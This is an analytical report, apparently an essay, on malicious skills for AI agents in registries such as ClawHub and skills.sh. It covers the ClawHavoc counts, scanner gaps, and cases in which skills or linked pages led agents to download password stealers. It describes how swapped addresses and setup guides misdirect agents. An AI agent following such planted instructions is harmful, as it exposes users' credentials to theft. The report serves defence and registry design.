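| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | 2,556 public skills | 49 |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | 3,984 skills, including removed ones | 76 |
| Koi | 1 February | 2,857 public skills | 341 |
| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | Skills from seven publishers | 386 |
| Koi's update | 16 February | Over 10,700 skills | 824 |
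| Antiy | 5 February | Packages from 12 publishers, including removed ones | 1,184 |

The two lowest counts were based on stricter standards or different material. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted only skills they had confirmed by hand, and ran out of time to check everything their software flagged. *ClawdPwned* may have collected its skills before the largest wave of uploads.

Antiy's total of 1,184 is the highest, though it dates from 11 days before Koi's 824. Antiy searched ClawHub's historical repository, which still contained skills that the registry had removed. Even so, its total is hard to reconcile with the 534 skills in which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had found critical security problems two days earlier. They had also examined a historical copy, and they counted each skill once, however many versions it had.

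Antiy may have counted several versions of the same skill, or the attackers may have uploaded hundreds more in those two days. Some evidence supports late uploads. A publisher missing from OpenSourceMalware's list accounted for 390 of Antiy's packages, and the count for hightower6eu rose from 314 on 2 February, in VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), to 677 in Antiy's report.

Koi's later count covered a larger registry. ClawHub had gained about 7,800 skills since the first count, and Koi found 483 more malicious ones, or about 6% of the growth. That is half the original rate, but it does not show that scanning worked, because Koi does not say how many of the additional malicious skills appeared after 7 February or whether ClawHub had already blocked some of them.

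### Weak evidence of inflated downloads

Li and colleagues write that the ClawHavoc attackers inflated downloads and ratings so that their skills appeared above honest ones. They give no data for this, and Koi's report does not mention the tactic, though O'Reilly's test had just shown that such manipulation was possible. OpenSourceMalware noticed that one malicious publisher had starred another's skills, which is a small sign of mutual promotion.

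The low average for hightower6eu is evidence against large-scale faking. Someone who could add thousands of downloads in an hour would have little reason to stop at an average of 20 per skill, although they might have concentrated the fake downloads on a few skills. The figures for another account, moonshine-100rze, look more suspicious. Antiy found 60 of its skills still available, with 14,285 downloads in total, an average of 238 each. But Antiy does not say how long the skills had been public or where the downloads came from.

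The password-manager company 1Password reported that a "Twitter" skill, then the most downloaded skill on ClawHub, delivered malware. The ranking gave it the most prominent place in the registry, whether its downloads were real or fake. ClawHub could check its download logs for inflated counts, but it has not published such an analysis.

### The checks ClawHub added

ClawHub first responded by adding a button for reporting skills. If three different users report a skill, the registry hides it automatically. This is quick, but three accounts could also hide an honest competitor's skill until somebody reviews it.

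The partnership with VirusTotal added automated checks. VirusTotal scans files with about 70 antivirus engines, which are of limited use against skills that only tell people to download malware. None of the engines flagged one of hightower6eu's skills, a supposed Yahoo Finance tool. VirusTotal therefore also uses a language model to read each skill in full and describe what it would do. The model detected that the Yahoo Finance skill told users to run a program from an untrusted source.

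According to OpenClaw, ClawHub approves skills that the model considers benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw called the system "not a silver bullet". It also appointed O'Reilly as its lead security adviser.

ClawHub later added its own review system, ClawScan. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koc, Rivera and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenClaw or NVIDIA, describe how it worked at the end of May. ClawScan collected results from VirusTotal, from a program that looks for dangerous patterns in code and text, and from SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that looks for risky instructions and excessive access. An OpenAI model then combined these results with information about the publisher and gave a single verdict. ClawScan rated 25,504 of 67,453 skills (38%) suspicious and 206 (0.3%) malicious.

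It is unclear whether these checks happen before anyone can install a skill. OpenClaw's February announcement says VirusTotal's scan runs separately after a skill is published, which could let people install the skill before the scan finishes. Koc and colleagues describe a check before a skill enters the catalogue. But *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh et al., 2026), which examined skills in July and August, found no mention in ClawHub's documentation of a mandatory review before publication.

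### What still got through

About a week after the VirusTotal scans began, someone published omnicogg, a skill advertised as connecting an agent to Reddit, Spotify and other services. It contained a hidden command that downloaded malware. On 6 March, Cohen (2026) reported in *Anatomy of a Deception* that it had gained over 5,000 downloads in 19 days. ClawHub's scanner and Koi's own tool for checking skills both missed the command. The scanner gave the skill only a medium-risk warning, and Koi's tool rated it harmless.

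The 5,000 downloads may not all be real. Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, recorded them ten days before Silverfort reported the flaw that let anyone inflate ClawHub's counts.

Public disclosure did not lead to prompt removal either. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found omnicogg still available in mid-May, about three months after it was published and ten weeks after Cohen's report. If downloads had continued at their early rate of about 260 a day, people would have downloaded it another 18,000 times in those ten weeks. ClawHub could have prevented those downloads by acting on the report, without better scanning.

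Omnicogg was one of five malicious skills that Unit 42 found unblocked between February and May. Two others posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and, as in ClawHavoc, used a false prerequisite to install a password stealer. ClawHub's checks had passed one of these two and given no verdict on the other.

The remaining two were financial schemes. One offered supposedly independent advice on banks and brokerages but sent users to links that earned its publisher a commission. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency so that the operator could buy a new token before everyone else. Neither needed malware, so an antivirus engine would have had little to detect. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

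Five skills are too few to estimate how often the checks failed, and Unit 42 does not say how many it examined. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger search, of 150,108 skills from seven registries, in the spring. The researchers' software flagged 620 skills, and they confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious. Of those, 230 came from ClawHub, about 0.6% of the skills collected there. ClawHub was already using VirusTotal and its own scanner at the time.

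The drop from Koi's 12% in February to Wang and colleagues' 0.6% may overstate any improvement, because the two studies used different methods. Much of the drop could also come from the registry's rapid growth, which made one unusually large campaign a smaller share of all skills.

### Warnings on nearly half of all skills

ClawHub could stop more malware by blocking every skill its scanners mark as suspicious, but that would remove a large part of the registry. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared the labels on three registries in March. ClawHub's scanners marked 46.8% of skills as suspicious, compared with 23% at skills.sh and 6% at SkillsDirectory.

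Differences between the registries' scanners seem to explain much of this gap. When Holzbauer and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner on both registries, it flagged 16.7% of skills on ClawHub and 14.0% on skills.sh. Those rates differ by a factor of 1.2, compared with a factor of two for the registries' own labels. The gap was somewhat larger when the researchers used a language model, which flagged 38.8% on ClawHub and 27.3% on skills.sh.

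Most skills marked suspicious are probably not malicious. If Wang and colleagues' 0.6% were the true rate on ClawHub and the scanners had marked every malicious skill, about one in 77 of the marked skills would be malicious. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since Wang and colleagues' software misses some malware, but it would have to be many times higher for most marked skills to be malicious. A warning that appears on nearly half of all skills is also easy to ignore.

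Scanners rarely agree on which skills to flag.

| Study | Skills checked by every scanner | Flagged by at least one scanner | Flagged by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues, five scanners on skills.sh | 27,111 | 8,402 | 33 |
| Koc and colleagues, three scanners on ClawHub | 67,453 | Not stated here | 468 |

Of the flagged skills, 72% in the first study and 82% in the second had a flag from only one scanner. Koc and colleagues explain this partly by what each scanner examines. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawScan judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 7%. But SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills that ClawScan judged suspicious. A skill can give an agent far too much access without containing malware, so both tools may be right even when they disagree about a skill.

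The scanners' different aims don't fully explain their results. In *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), two people judged 180 ClawHub skills without seeing what the scanners had found. Each scanner caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look. Of the 180 skills, 80 had been flagged by at least one scanner, but the reviewers flagged only 69, so they must have cleared at least 11 of those 80. The researchers drew their sample from the 276 skills whose files they could match exactly to an archived copy, so the figures may not hold for the whole registry. They still suggest that every scanner misses many real problems and that some flags are false alarms.

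Looking at the project a skill comes from can rule out some false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues examined 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged a skill, comparing each skill with its GitHub project. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. A skill that runs commands on a server, for example, is less alarming inside a well-documented project for managing servers. But the researchers read only part of each project, and an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill. They also had to leave out ClawHub because its skills do not come with a GitHub project to compare.

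### Whether the top of the charts is safer

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found critical problems in 13.4% of all skills on ClawHub but in none of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. They suggest that popularity and community curation may bring better skills to the top. However, they did not scan the rest of skills.sh, so they caution that the two registries are hard to compare.

Finding no critical problems in the top 100 skills is limited evidence that popular skills are safe. Even if 3% of similar skills had critical problems, a sample of 100 would contain none about 5% of the time. The comparison with ClawHub is also misleading if skills.sh as a whole has little malware. Wang and colleagues confirmed seven malicious skills among the roughly 31,000 they collected there. At that rate, 100 random skills would contain 0.02 malicious ones on average, so the top 100 would almost certainly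 have looked clean even if popularity had no effect on safety.

The top skills on skills.sh also included a malicious one. Li and colleagues report that it had more than 1.7 million installs by early August 2026, about half as many as Vercel's popular *find-skills*. Some of those installs may have been fake, but the skill would have looked extremely popular either way.

Rotifer reported that a third of the 50 most downloaded skills on ClawHub carried a "Suspicious" label. Two of the top three were no longer available through the registry's download service. This does not show that they were malicious. Rotifer's own scan found many powerful commands in the leading skills, but these were consistent with the skills' stated functions.

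In Holzbauer and colleagues' figures for skills.sh, scanner flag rates differ little by popularity. At least one of the registry's scanners flagged 16% of skills with over 1,000 installs, 21% of skills from GitHub projects with over 1,000 stars, and 19% of skills overall. Since most flags are probably false alarms, these rates may reflect what popular skills do more than how many are malicious.

Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another registry, SkillsMP, leaving out the most popular skills and those that almost nobody used. The table shows the share with signs of malicious intent.

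| Registry | Lower band | Middle band | Upper band |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, by downloads | 4.6% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| SkillsMP, by stars | 5.8% | 7.4% | 6.6% |

On ClawHub, the rate falls as popularity rises, although only the difference between the lowest and highest bands is statistically clear. There is no such trend on SkillsMP. About a third of the skills with these signs were hacking tools openly described as such, which security professionals also use, so the share of disguised malware is lower than these rates. Pandey and colleagues conclude that popularity is not a reliable sign of safety on either registry.

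Even if popular skills are less often malicious, each malicious one can reach more people. Xiong and Zhang found that the top 10% of ClawHub skills received 47% of all downloads. Suppose the malware rate was 2.0% in that top tenth and 4.6% in the rest, and that malicious skills were downloaded as often as others in their group. The top tenth would then contain less than 5% of the malicious skills but account for about 28% of their downloads.

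## Skills that passed review and changed afterwards

ClawHub rescans every active skill daily, so it may detect malicious code that a publisher later adds to a harmless skill. But many skills send the agent to web pages for documentation or installation instructions. Whoever controls those pages can edit them without changing the skill, and a scanner that checks only the skill's files would not detect the edit.

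### How an approved skill can change

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) reports that a registry can host a skill uploaded as a package or list one that stays in a linked repository. The author of a linked skill can edit its files after the registry has checked them. The edited skill keeps its users' earlier approval, so it can turn malicious much as the browser extensions did through updates.

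If a skill links to a web page, its behavior can change after review without any edit to the skill itself. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) warns that when a skill tells the agent to install a program by following the instructions on a page, those instructions may be harmless on the day of the review and direct the agent to run something else a month later.

Agents don't reliably notice that an address is wrong. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) tested 15 altered copies of real skills, in which researchers had replaced addresses with ones they controlled. They added no instructions, and ten copies differed from the originals by at most two lines. In three cases, for example, the coding agent Cline downloaded an installer from the substituted address. The test shows that changing an address can be enough to misdirect an agent, but it doesn't measure how often attackers do this.

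### AIR's advertised test skill

On 22 June 2026 the security company AIR reported that it had used a changing link to reach about 26,000 agents. It presented its test skill, "brand-landingpage", as a way to design a web page using Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR aimed the skill at people without a technical background.

AIR first submitted the skill to a GitHub collection that had 156 skills and around 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. The skill sent the agent to a website owned by AIR for Stitch's setup instructions. At first its link led to Google's genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email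 address and did nothing else, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Reading the skill would not have helped most users. Hoppe (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that an honest author could have written the same instructions for a new and changing product. Only the address was wrong, and few people know the correct one from memory.

Outsiders have confirmed the method but not its reach. Hoppe found the submission, its review and the skill on GitHub. The Hacker News notes that others had independently shown that scanners overlook linked pages. The figure of 26,000 agents, and the claim that some ran on corporate accounts, come from AIR alone. AIR was launching its own managed marketplace for skills, so it had a commercial reason to make public ones look unsafe.

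The 26,000 agents may also belong to fewer than 26,000 people. AIR counted the agents from the email addresses they sent back, and The Hacker News does not say whether AIR removed duplicates. But the count would miss anyone who installed the skill and stopped using it before the page changed.

The skill was still in the collection on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report. It was harmless as long as AIR controlled the website and put nothing malicious on the page. If AIR gave up the address, a new owner could use the remaining copies of the skill to send their own instructions to people's agents.

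### The Paperclip copies on skills.sh

In August, the security company Zenity reported an attack on skills.sh, Vercel's registry. The attacker copied skills from Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and waited nine days before making the copies malicious. The dates come from Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copies Paperclip's public code to a GitHub account with a similar name |
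| 5 July | skills.sh shows the first installs, while the skills are still clean |
| 11 July | The attacker adds malicious setup instructions. The skills are eighth on the 24-hour trending list |
| 1 August | Zenity notices the skills, which are still trending |
| 2 August | Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, remove them |

The main skill files described legitimate tasks. The malicious part was in a separate setup guide, which the agent would open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. The guide made the agent download a program that collected passwords and access keys.

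By the time of the removal, skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family and nearly 300,000 for some individual skills. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. This suggests people usually installed all six at once. If so, the 1.7 million represents somewhat under 300,000 separate installations, and fewer users if some installed the skills more than once or on several machines. Zenity says it doesn't know how many victims there were.

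Most of the installs seem to have come after the skills turned malicious, although The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes the attackers as waiting for downloads to pile up before they struck. If 46,600 was the total up to 11 July, about 97% of the eventual 1.7 million installs came after the change. The 46,600 figure comes from a 24-hour list, so it might cover only the previous 24 hours. Even at that rate, the six days since the first installs would add up to about 280,000, a sixth of the final total.

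So the clean period probably mattered more because it got the skills listed and onto the trending list than because it brought users. A malicious update to a browser extension usually reaches an audience that took years to build, but removing these skills soon after 11 July would have prevented most of the installs.

Some of the installs may have been fake. One of the copies already showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after the attacker's account became active, which is a lot for an unknown publisher. Zenity doesn't discuss whether the attacker inflated the counts. Vercel could check its records for fake installs and for how many installs came from people who had opened the trending list.

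The same attacker put two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Researchers outside Zenity identified the first in under two hours and the second within one hour, but downloads of both continued until 26 July. Nobody seems to have reported the skills for three weeks, even though they were on a public trending list. They were removed less than 12 hours after Zenity reported them.

This case has more outside support than AIR's test. An Internet Archive capture shows the skills on the trending list, public advisories cover the PyPI packages, and the two platforms acted on the report. Zenity's account of what the program stole comes from its own analysis, and Zenity, like AIR, sells security products.

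### A trojan that passed three audits

On 26 November AIR reported a campaign it called TrojanPony. Attackers had published supposedly improved copies of popular skills for coding agents, including ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills. The copies did the same work as the originals but also installed a Windows trojan that could steal passwords. iFynx's *TrojanPony* (2026) dates the first copies to between 26 July and 1 August.

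This seems to have been a failed audit rather than a change after approval. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), a detailed summary of AIR's findings, describes the malicious files as part of the skills, with no clean first version or later swap. The audit dates are not public, so the skills could have changed afterwards, but no evidence suggests they did.

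On 29 November, about four months after the first fakes appeared, one copy was still listed on skills.sh. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that its page had an install command and passing results from the scanners Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk. The GitHub account that had published it was gone, so the command may no longer have worked. I have seen no report of anyone trying it.

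The failure should not have been a surprise, because Judson and Hess had reported in June, in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), that they got past all three of the scanners skills.sh then used, as well as ClawHub's and Cisco's. The scanners may have mainly checked the written instructions, while the harmful code was in a bundled program file. AIR also found that nobody had submitted the malicious file to VirusTotal, so its antivirus engines had not examined it.

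AIR counted 487 affected repositories:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Copies of the fake skills | 413 |
| A fake PC version of the game GTA VI, and 50 copies made by bots | 51 |
| Projects hijacked from a real developer | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop apps | 3 |

The 413 copies are places where the malware was available, not victims. Some may come from developers who wanted the skill, and others from bots. The number of people who ran the code is unknown, according to OchtendKrant's *A counterfeit Claude Code skill behaves like the original* (2026), an AI-compiled summary of press reports. AIR produced the total itself, though anyone could look at the listing and its three passes.

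### What brought people to the skills

The three cases relied on different signals, and their figures for reach measure different things.

| | AIR's test | Paperclip copies | TrojanPony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mentioned a Google product | Copied from real skills | Copied, often with "improved" added |
| Stars | 36,000, from the collection | None reported | 2,482 across five repositories |
| Advertising | Instagram | None reported | None reported |
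| Scanner results | Passed all those AIR tried | None reported | Three passes on skills.sh |
| Reported reach | 26,000 agents | 1.7 million installs | 487 repositories |

Copied names probably explain much of how the two real attacks spread. Someone who already wanted Paperclip's skills could find the attacker's version and see the expected name and functions. Registries often do little to prevent this. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* notes that skill names are not reserved for their original authors, and that anyone can call a skill "official" unless the marketplace stops them. The word "improved" may also have given people a reason to prefer the copy. But a copied name alone would not put a skill on a trending list, so it can't fully explain the Paperclip figures.

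The stars are harder to assess. The 36,000 stars next to AIR's skill were for the whole collection. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) reports that AIR suspects the attackers inflated TrojanPony's 2,482 stars. At the lowest 2024 price of ten cents each, those stars would have cost about $250. OchtendKrant adds that the five repositories reached GitHub's trending lists. If so, the stars may have attracted views as well as reassured users, though they may have been for the fake apps rather than the skills. The hijacked projects had real stars, 3,300 in one case, which people had given before the attacker added anything.

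This evidence does not show how many users the stars persuaded. In a randomised experiment, Shen and colleagues found no detectable effect from adding up to about 70 stars, but they did not test anywhere near 36,000.

Advertising may explain most of the reach of AIR's test. It brought the skill to people who might never have looked through a skill collection, without relying on search position or star count. The stars and clean scans could still have reassured those who checked. AIR's result would be much more informative if it published the number of installs before and after the advertisement began, or the share that came from people who clicked on it.

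A "passed" label can help a skill reach more users by reassuring them and by keeping the skill visible. Some registries flag skills or limit their visibility based on scan results, so a malicious skill that the scan misses also avoids those restrictions. Nobody appears to have tested how much the label itself affects installs.

Passes from three scanners can look like much stronger evidence than they are. Suppose each scanner misses one malicious skill in five. All three would miss a given malicious skill less than 1% of the time if their mistakes were independent (0.2³ = 0.008), but 20% of the time if they always missed the same skills. The passes on the ponytail copy are what we would expect if the scanners tend to miss the same kinds of skills, although one case can't establish how often that happens.

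### Why copies outlive a removal

GitHub users can fork a repository, which copies it to their own account. The fork remains when the original is removed, so 413 copies of the TrojanPony skills were still on GitHub after the account that first published them was gone.

Finding the copies is difficult too. In mrveiss's *The one you reported is gone. This one is still up*, a developer describes reporting a malicious imitation of book-to-skill, a tool that turns books into skills. GitHub removed it six days later, on 23 August. The developer then compared all the repositories with the same name and found a second imitation, apparently by someone else, which was still available on 14 September. GitHub users cannot search for files identical to a known malicious one, and GitHub does not index the contents of compressed archives. The second imitation had no stars or forks, so few people may have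 found it on GitHub, but it had a convincing website with a download button.

Registries can also leave copies of removed skills behind. TrendAI identified 39 malicious skills that ClawHub had taken down but whose code was still in the registry's GitHub repository. Such an archive is useful to researchers and probably exposes few ordinary users, since they don't look for skills there. A copy in another registry or a popular collection is more dangerous, because people may find it without learning that the original was taken down.

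The copies on users' own machines also remain. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that people who had installed the skills Zenity found would have to remove them manually. Vercel and Microsoft removed only the listings and repositories, whereas Chrome can disable a malicious extension on every device. Anyone whose agent ran the malicious program would also need to replace the passwords and keys it could have read, because deleting the skill would not undo a theft.

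The danger of a surviving copy depends on where the malicious code is kept. If a skill fetches the code from an outside page, shutting down that page can make every copy harmless, including those nobody has found. The TrojanPony copies carried their own malicious files, so each one could still infect a computer after the original had disappeared.

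## What skill registries should change in ranking and review

Most of the protections that could have limited attacks such as ClawHavoc and the Paperclip copies already exist in some marketplace, but no major catalogue for agents has all of them. Each has drawbacks, which often affect honest publishers.

### What four catalogues do now

ClawHub starts automated security checks when someone publishes a skill. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, new releases "may" stay out of its normal install and download pages until review finishes. That wording does not guarantee that a skill is checked before anyone can install it. For plugins, which can add program code to the agent, OpenClaw tells publishers to expect the wait.

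Vercel's skills.sh lists public skills from GitHub once people install them with Vercel's command-line tool, but it doesn't store them. As Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* explains, the first install triggers an automated review, so at least one person gets the skill before it is reviewed. A change to the files triggers another review. Vercel hides suspicious skills from rankings and search but leaves their pages up with a warning.

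Partner companies also audit the skills, and Vercel's *About skills.sh* says that a skill drops out of the directory entirely only if it fails every partner's audit. That rule probably removes very few skills, because scanners rarely agree on which ones to flag.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data through programs called MCP servers. Its official registry lists servers, not skills. The registry checks that publishers control the name they publish under, but leaves most safety work, including code scanning, to others. Users "should assume minimal-to-no moderation", according to *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*. When the registry launched, Model Context Protocol (2025) expected the marketplaces built into AI applications to select servers for their own users.

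Anthropic's plugin directory is the strictest of the four. A plugin bundles skills, MCP connections and other tools into one download. Anthropic scans every version before release, and by default one of its reviewers then publishes it. For some plugins, later versions go live automatically once they pass the scan.

| | ClawHub | skills.sh | MCP Registry | Anthropic's plugins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
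| Security check | Automated, usually before release | Automated, after the first install | Left to others | Automated, then a reviewer by default |
| Popularity measure | Downloads | Anonymous installs | Left to others | Installs |
| Proof of publisher's identity | Account must control the publishing name | GitHub project shown | Control of a GitHub account or web domain | Write access to the GitHub project |
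| Installed copies after removal | Not stated | Not stated | Left to others | Anthropic may remove them |

### Keeping unreviewed skills off the charts

Jamieson O'Reilly's test skill reached the top of ClawHub's download chart before anyone had reviewed it. A registry should keep every unreviewed version out of its charts, featured places and the results that agents choose from automatically. People with a direct link could still install an unreviewed version after a warning.

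Li and colleagues propose a stricter rule that would make review mandatory before publication. The milder rule would let authors share unfinished work with people who already know them, but would not give strangers' skills a prominent place. Vercel has adopted part of the milder rule by hiding skills that fail its automated review.

The main objection is that automated review misses malware. The Paperclip copies stayed on the skills.sh trending list for three weeks after they turned malicious. If Vercel's system for reviewing changed files was running in July, it missed them. Registries should therefore require a person to examine a skill before it can appear on a chart.

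Human review of every skill that qualifies for a chart is feasible because the number of chart places doesn't grow with the registry. In the first half of February, ClawHub gained about 520 skills a day. If each review takes half an hour, checking all of them would take 260 hours a day. If 20 skills a day newly qualify for a chart, checking only those would take 10 hours.

Agents' automatic choices need the same protection. Anthropic's directory of connectors (listings for MCP servers) makes every entry eligible for suggestion in users' conversations, including those that have passed only an automated scan. A safer default would let the agent pick only skills that a person has reviewed, unless the user names another.

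Honest newcomers would lose visibility under this rule, and without views they may never gain the users they need to reach a chart or attract a reviewer. A registry could reserve a small share of views for new skills that have passed a scan by listing them in a separate section that people can see but agents don't choose from.

Suppose people view 100,000 listings a day and the registry reserves 5% of those views for 500 new skills. Each skill gets ten views a day, and if one viewer in ten installs it, it gains one user a day. A malicious skill that goes undetected for two weeks would gain 14 users. But hightower6eu, a publisher in the ClawHavoc campaign, uploaded at least 354 skills. Adding that many to the 500 would have given it about 40% of the reserved views. The limit on reserved views therefore has to apply to each publisher and to groups of near-identical skills. ClawHub's command-line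 tool also promotes new skills, but less cautiously, since its "explore" command lists the newest first by default.

### Counting people instead of downloads

In February 2026 the security company Mitiga published a skill on skills.sh that posed as a testing tool and inflated its download count, according to Li and colleagues. When a developer used the skill, it copied their whole project to an outside server. O'Reilly and Silverfort found ClawHub's download count just as easy to inflate in their tests.

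Popularity charts should count distinct, logged-in people who install a skill. ClawHub already collects this figure, and OpenClaw discards reports of installs from skills.sh to keep them out of the count. It would be better for OpenClaw's CLI to sort skills by installs too, but it lists downloads as a sort option and keeps the older install-based sorting only for compatibility.

Vercel relies on anonymous data instead. It removes duplicate installs every hour, then discards the identifier it used to recognise them, according to its privacy information. This protects users but may let the same machine count again an hour later. To compensate, Vercel has an AI agent look for suspicious patterns, such as installs spread evenly around the clock or sudden growth that no tweet or tutorial explains. A person confirms each finding before Vercel reduces a skill's count or excludes it. People began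 inflating their counts within days of the site's launch.

Requiring a login won't stop someone who buys accounts. Fake GitHub stars cost as little as ten cents each in 2024, so 4,000 fake installers would cost $400 at that price. A registry should therefore give little weight to accounts that are new or have done almost nothing else. Li and colleagues suggest weighting verified results of installation as well. ClawHub would have to collect more data to do this, because uninstalling a skill doesn't lower its install count. A skill that everyone deletes after a minute looks as popular as one they keep.

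Some honest users will never log in or will turn reporting off. Rankings can still be useful if this affects competing skills about equally, though skills aimed at privacy-conscious users would probably rank lower than they should.

Displaying more accurate counts may not prevent many infections, because modest fake counts had no detectable effect on downloads in randomised experiments by Shen and colleagues. The stronger reason to improve counting is that counts determine where skills rank. Shen and colleagues also call for signals that are harder to fake, partly because AI agents may be easier to fool than developers.

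### No credit for an unreviewed update

The fake Solidity extension on Open VSX had an update 16 days newer than the real extension's, which may have been enough to rank it higher. On ClawHub, Zhang recovered lost rankings by publishing new version numbers without changing any code. Registries should rank a skill by its last reviewed version until they have reviewed the new one. The listing could show that an update is awaiting review, but the update's date should not improve the skill's ranking.

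Two catalogues already handle pending versions separately from published ones. Anthropic keeps serving the last published version while it holds a new one, and ClawHub leaves pending plugin releases out of the public version list. Neither company explains how a pending version affects ranking.

If the ranking measured maintenance over months, waiting a few days for the credit would hardly matter to authors who maintain their skills, but it would matter a lot to an attacker whose skill is likely to last only a week.

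### What agents should see

Silverfort's agent chose the company's test skill and listed the skill's score as the reason. That score combined relevance with downloads. ClawHub's search command still returns each skill's name, owner and a single relevance score.

ClawHub already has more useful information. For human visitors, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* separates the audit result from the risk level, which describes how much power a skill has when used as intended. A well-behaved skill for publishing articles can therefore have a medium risk level. An agent should receive the audit result and the risk level, along with the publisher's verified identity and the version reviewed. The number of installers should be a separate field that the agent can ignore.

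Giving an agent more information could also mislead it. Allouah and colleagues found that shopping agents strongly favoured products with a badge from the shop. If a registry approves a malicious skill by mistake, the approval may make an agent more likely to trust that skill. The registry should therefore remove skills that fail its minimum standard before it sends any results. The agent could then choose among the remaining skills by how well they fit the task, without having to decide how much an approval should count.

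A verified identity shows who published a skill, not whether they are honest. The MCP Registry asks publishers to prove through GitHub or a web domain that they control a name, as Model Context Protocol explains. This would stop a stranger from publishing under Paperclip's name, but not from registering a similar domain. It also wouldn't stop attackers who control the real maintainer's account, as the axios attackers did. An agent should use identity to help find the right skill, not as a substitute for review.

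### Reviewing the most dangerous skills first

When a registry has more skills than its reviewers can check, the order of review affects how many people are exposed to malicious ones. Omnicogg, the skill with a hidden download command, gained over 5,000 recorded downloads in 19 days. A reviewer working strictly by date could have spent those 19 days on skills that nobody installed.

For skills that people can already install, a registry should multiply the expected number of installs by a score for the access the skill asks for:

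priority = expected installs per day × access score

In a hypothetical queue, three skills are waiting for one reviewer, who needs a day for each. All three stay available until the reviewer reaches them. An access score of 5 means a malicious version would do about five times as much harm per user as one with a score of 1.

| Skill, in order of arrival | Installs a day | Access score | Priority |
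|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe formatter | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Slide designer | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Email manager | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |

Multiplying each skill's priority by the days until its review is finished gives its weighted exposure.

| Order of review | Calculation | Weighted exposure |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 50 × 1 + 400 × 2 + 1,000 × 3 | 3,850 |
| Most installs first | 400 × 1 + 1,000 × 2 + 50 × 3 | 2,550 |
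| Highest priority first | 1,000 × 1 + 400 × 2 + 50 × 3 | 1,950 |

Reviewing by priority halves the weighted exposure without any extra work. If all three skills were equally likely to be malicious, it would also halve the expected harm. But it allows 1,150 installs before review, compared with 950 if the reviewer starts with the most installed skill. The reviewer should start with the email manager only if its access makes it more than twice as dangerous per user as the slide designer.

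Review times usually differ. Suppose skill A has priority a and takes s days to review, while skill B has priority b and takes t days. Reviewing A first adds b × s to the exposure because B has to wait, and reviewing B first adds a × t. A should therefore go first if its score, a ÷ s, is higher than B's, b ÷ t. If the email manager took three days and the slide designer half a day, their scores would be 333 and 800, so the slide designer should go first.

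No registry appears to have published a rule like this. ClawHub shows publishers their place in a "prioritized" scan queue, but OpenClaw's guide to the command doesn't explain what determines priority. Vercel's system has a crude version, since a skill that nobody installs never triggers a review.

A registry can only estimate how many installs a new skill will get. It could start with the publisher's record and the popularity of similar skills, then revise the estimate every few hours. When a publisher updates a skill, the estimate should include the existing users who will receive the update. The registry should also judge a skill's access from its contents rather than from what the publisher declares, because an attacker would declare less access than the skill uses.

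Attackers could also split a campaign into many small skills. Hightower6eu's skills averaged only about 20 downloads, so most would individually have been a low priority for review. The registry should add up the installs of near-identical skills and review them together.

Unpopular skills could wait forever for review as more popular ones keep arriving. Reserving perhaps a tenth of reviewers' time for the oldest items would prevent that. It would also let the registry test its estimates by checking for malware in a sample of the skills it had ranked as unimportant.

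### A closer look after a thousand installs

A skill that starts with few downloads may need a second review when it becomes popular. The omnicogg skill averaged about 260 downloads a day, so a threshold of 1,000 downloads would have sent it to a human reviewer within four days.

Anthropic uses this trigger for connectors. It lists those that pass an automated scan as "Community" connectors, and may then move the ones it considers highly useful to a slower "Verified" review, in which people test each tool. But Anthropic says verification "isn't a security audit". To find malware, a registry's reviewers would need to look for hidden commands and unexpected outside addresses as well as check that the tools work.

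Once a skill has crossed the threshold, a person should check every new version before its release, because a skill that passes a single review can turn malicious later. The leading Paperclip copy had 7,800 installs on the day it turned malicious, and a reviewer who looked a day earlier would have found it clean.

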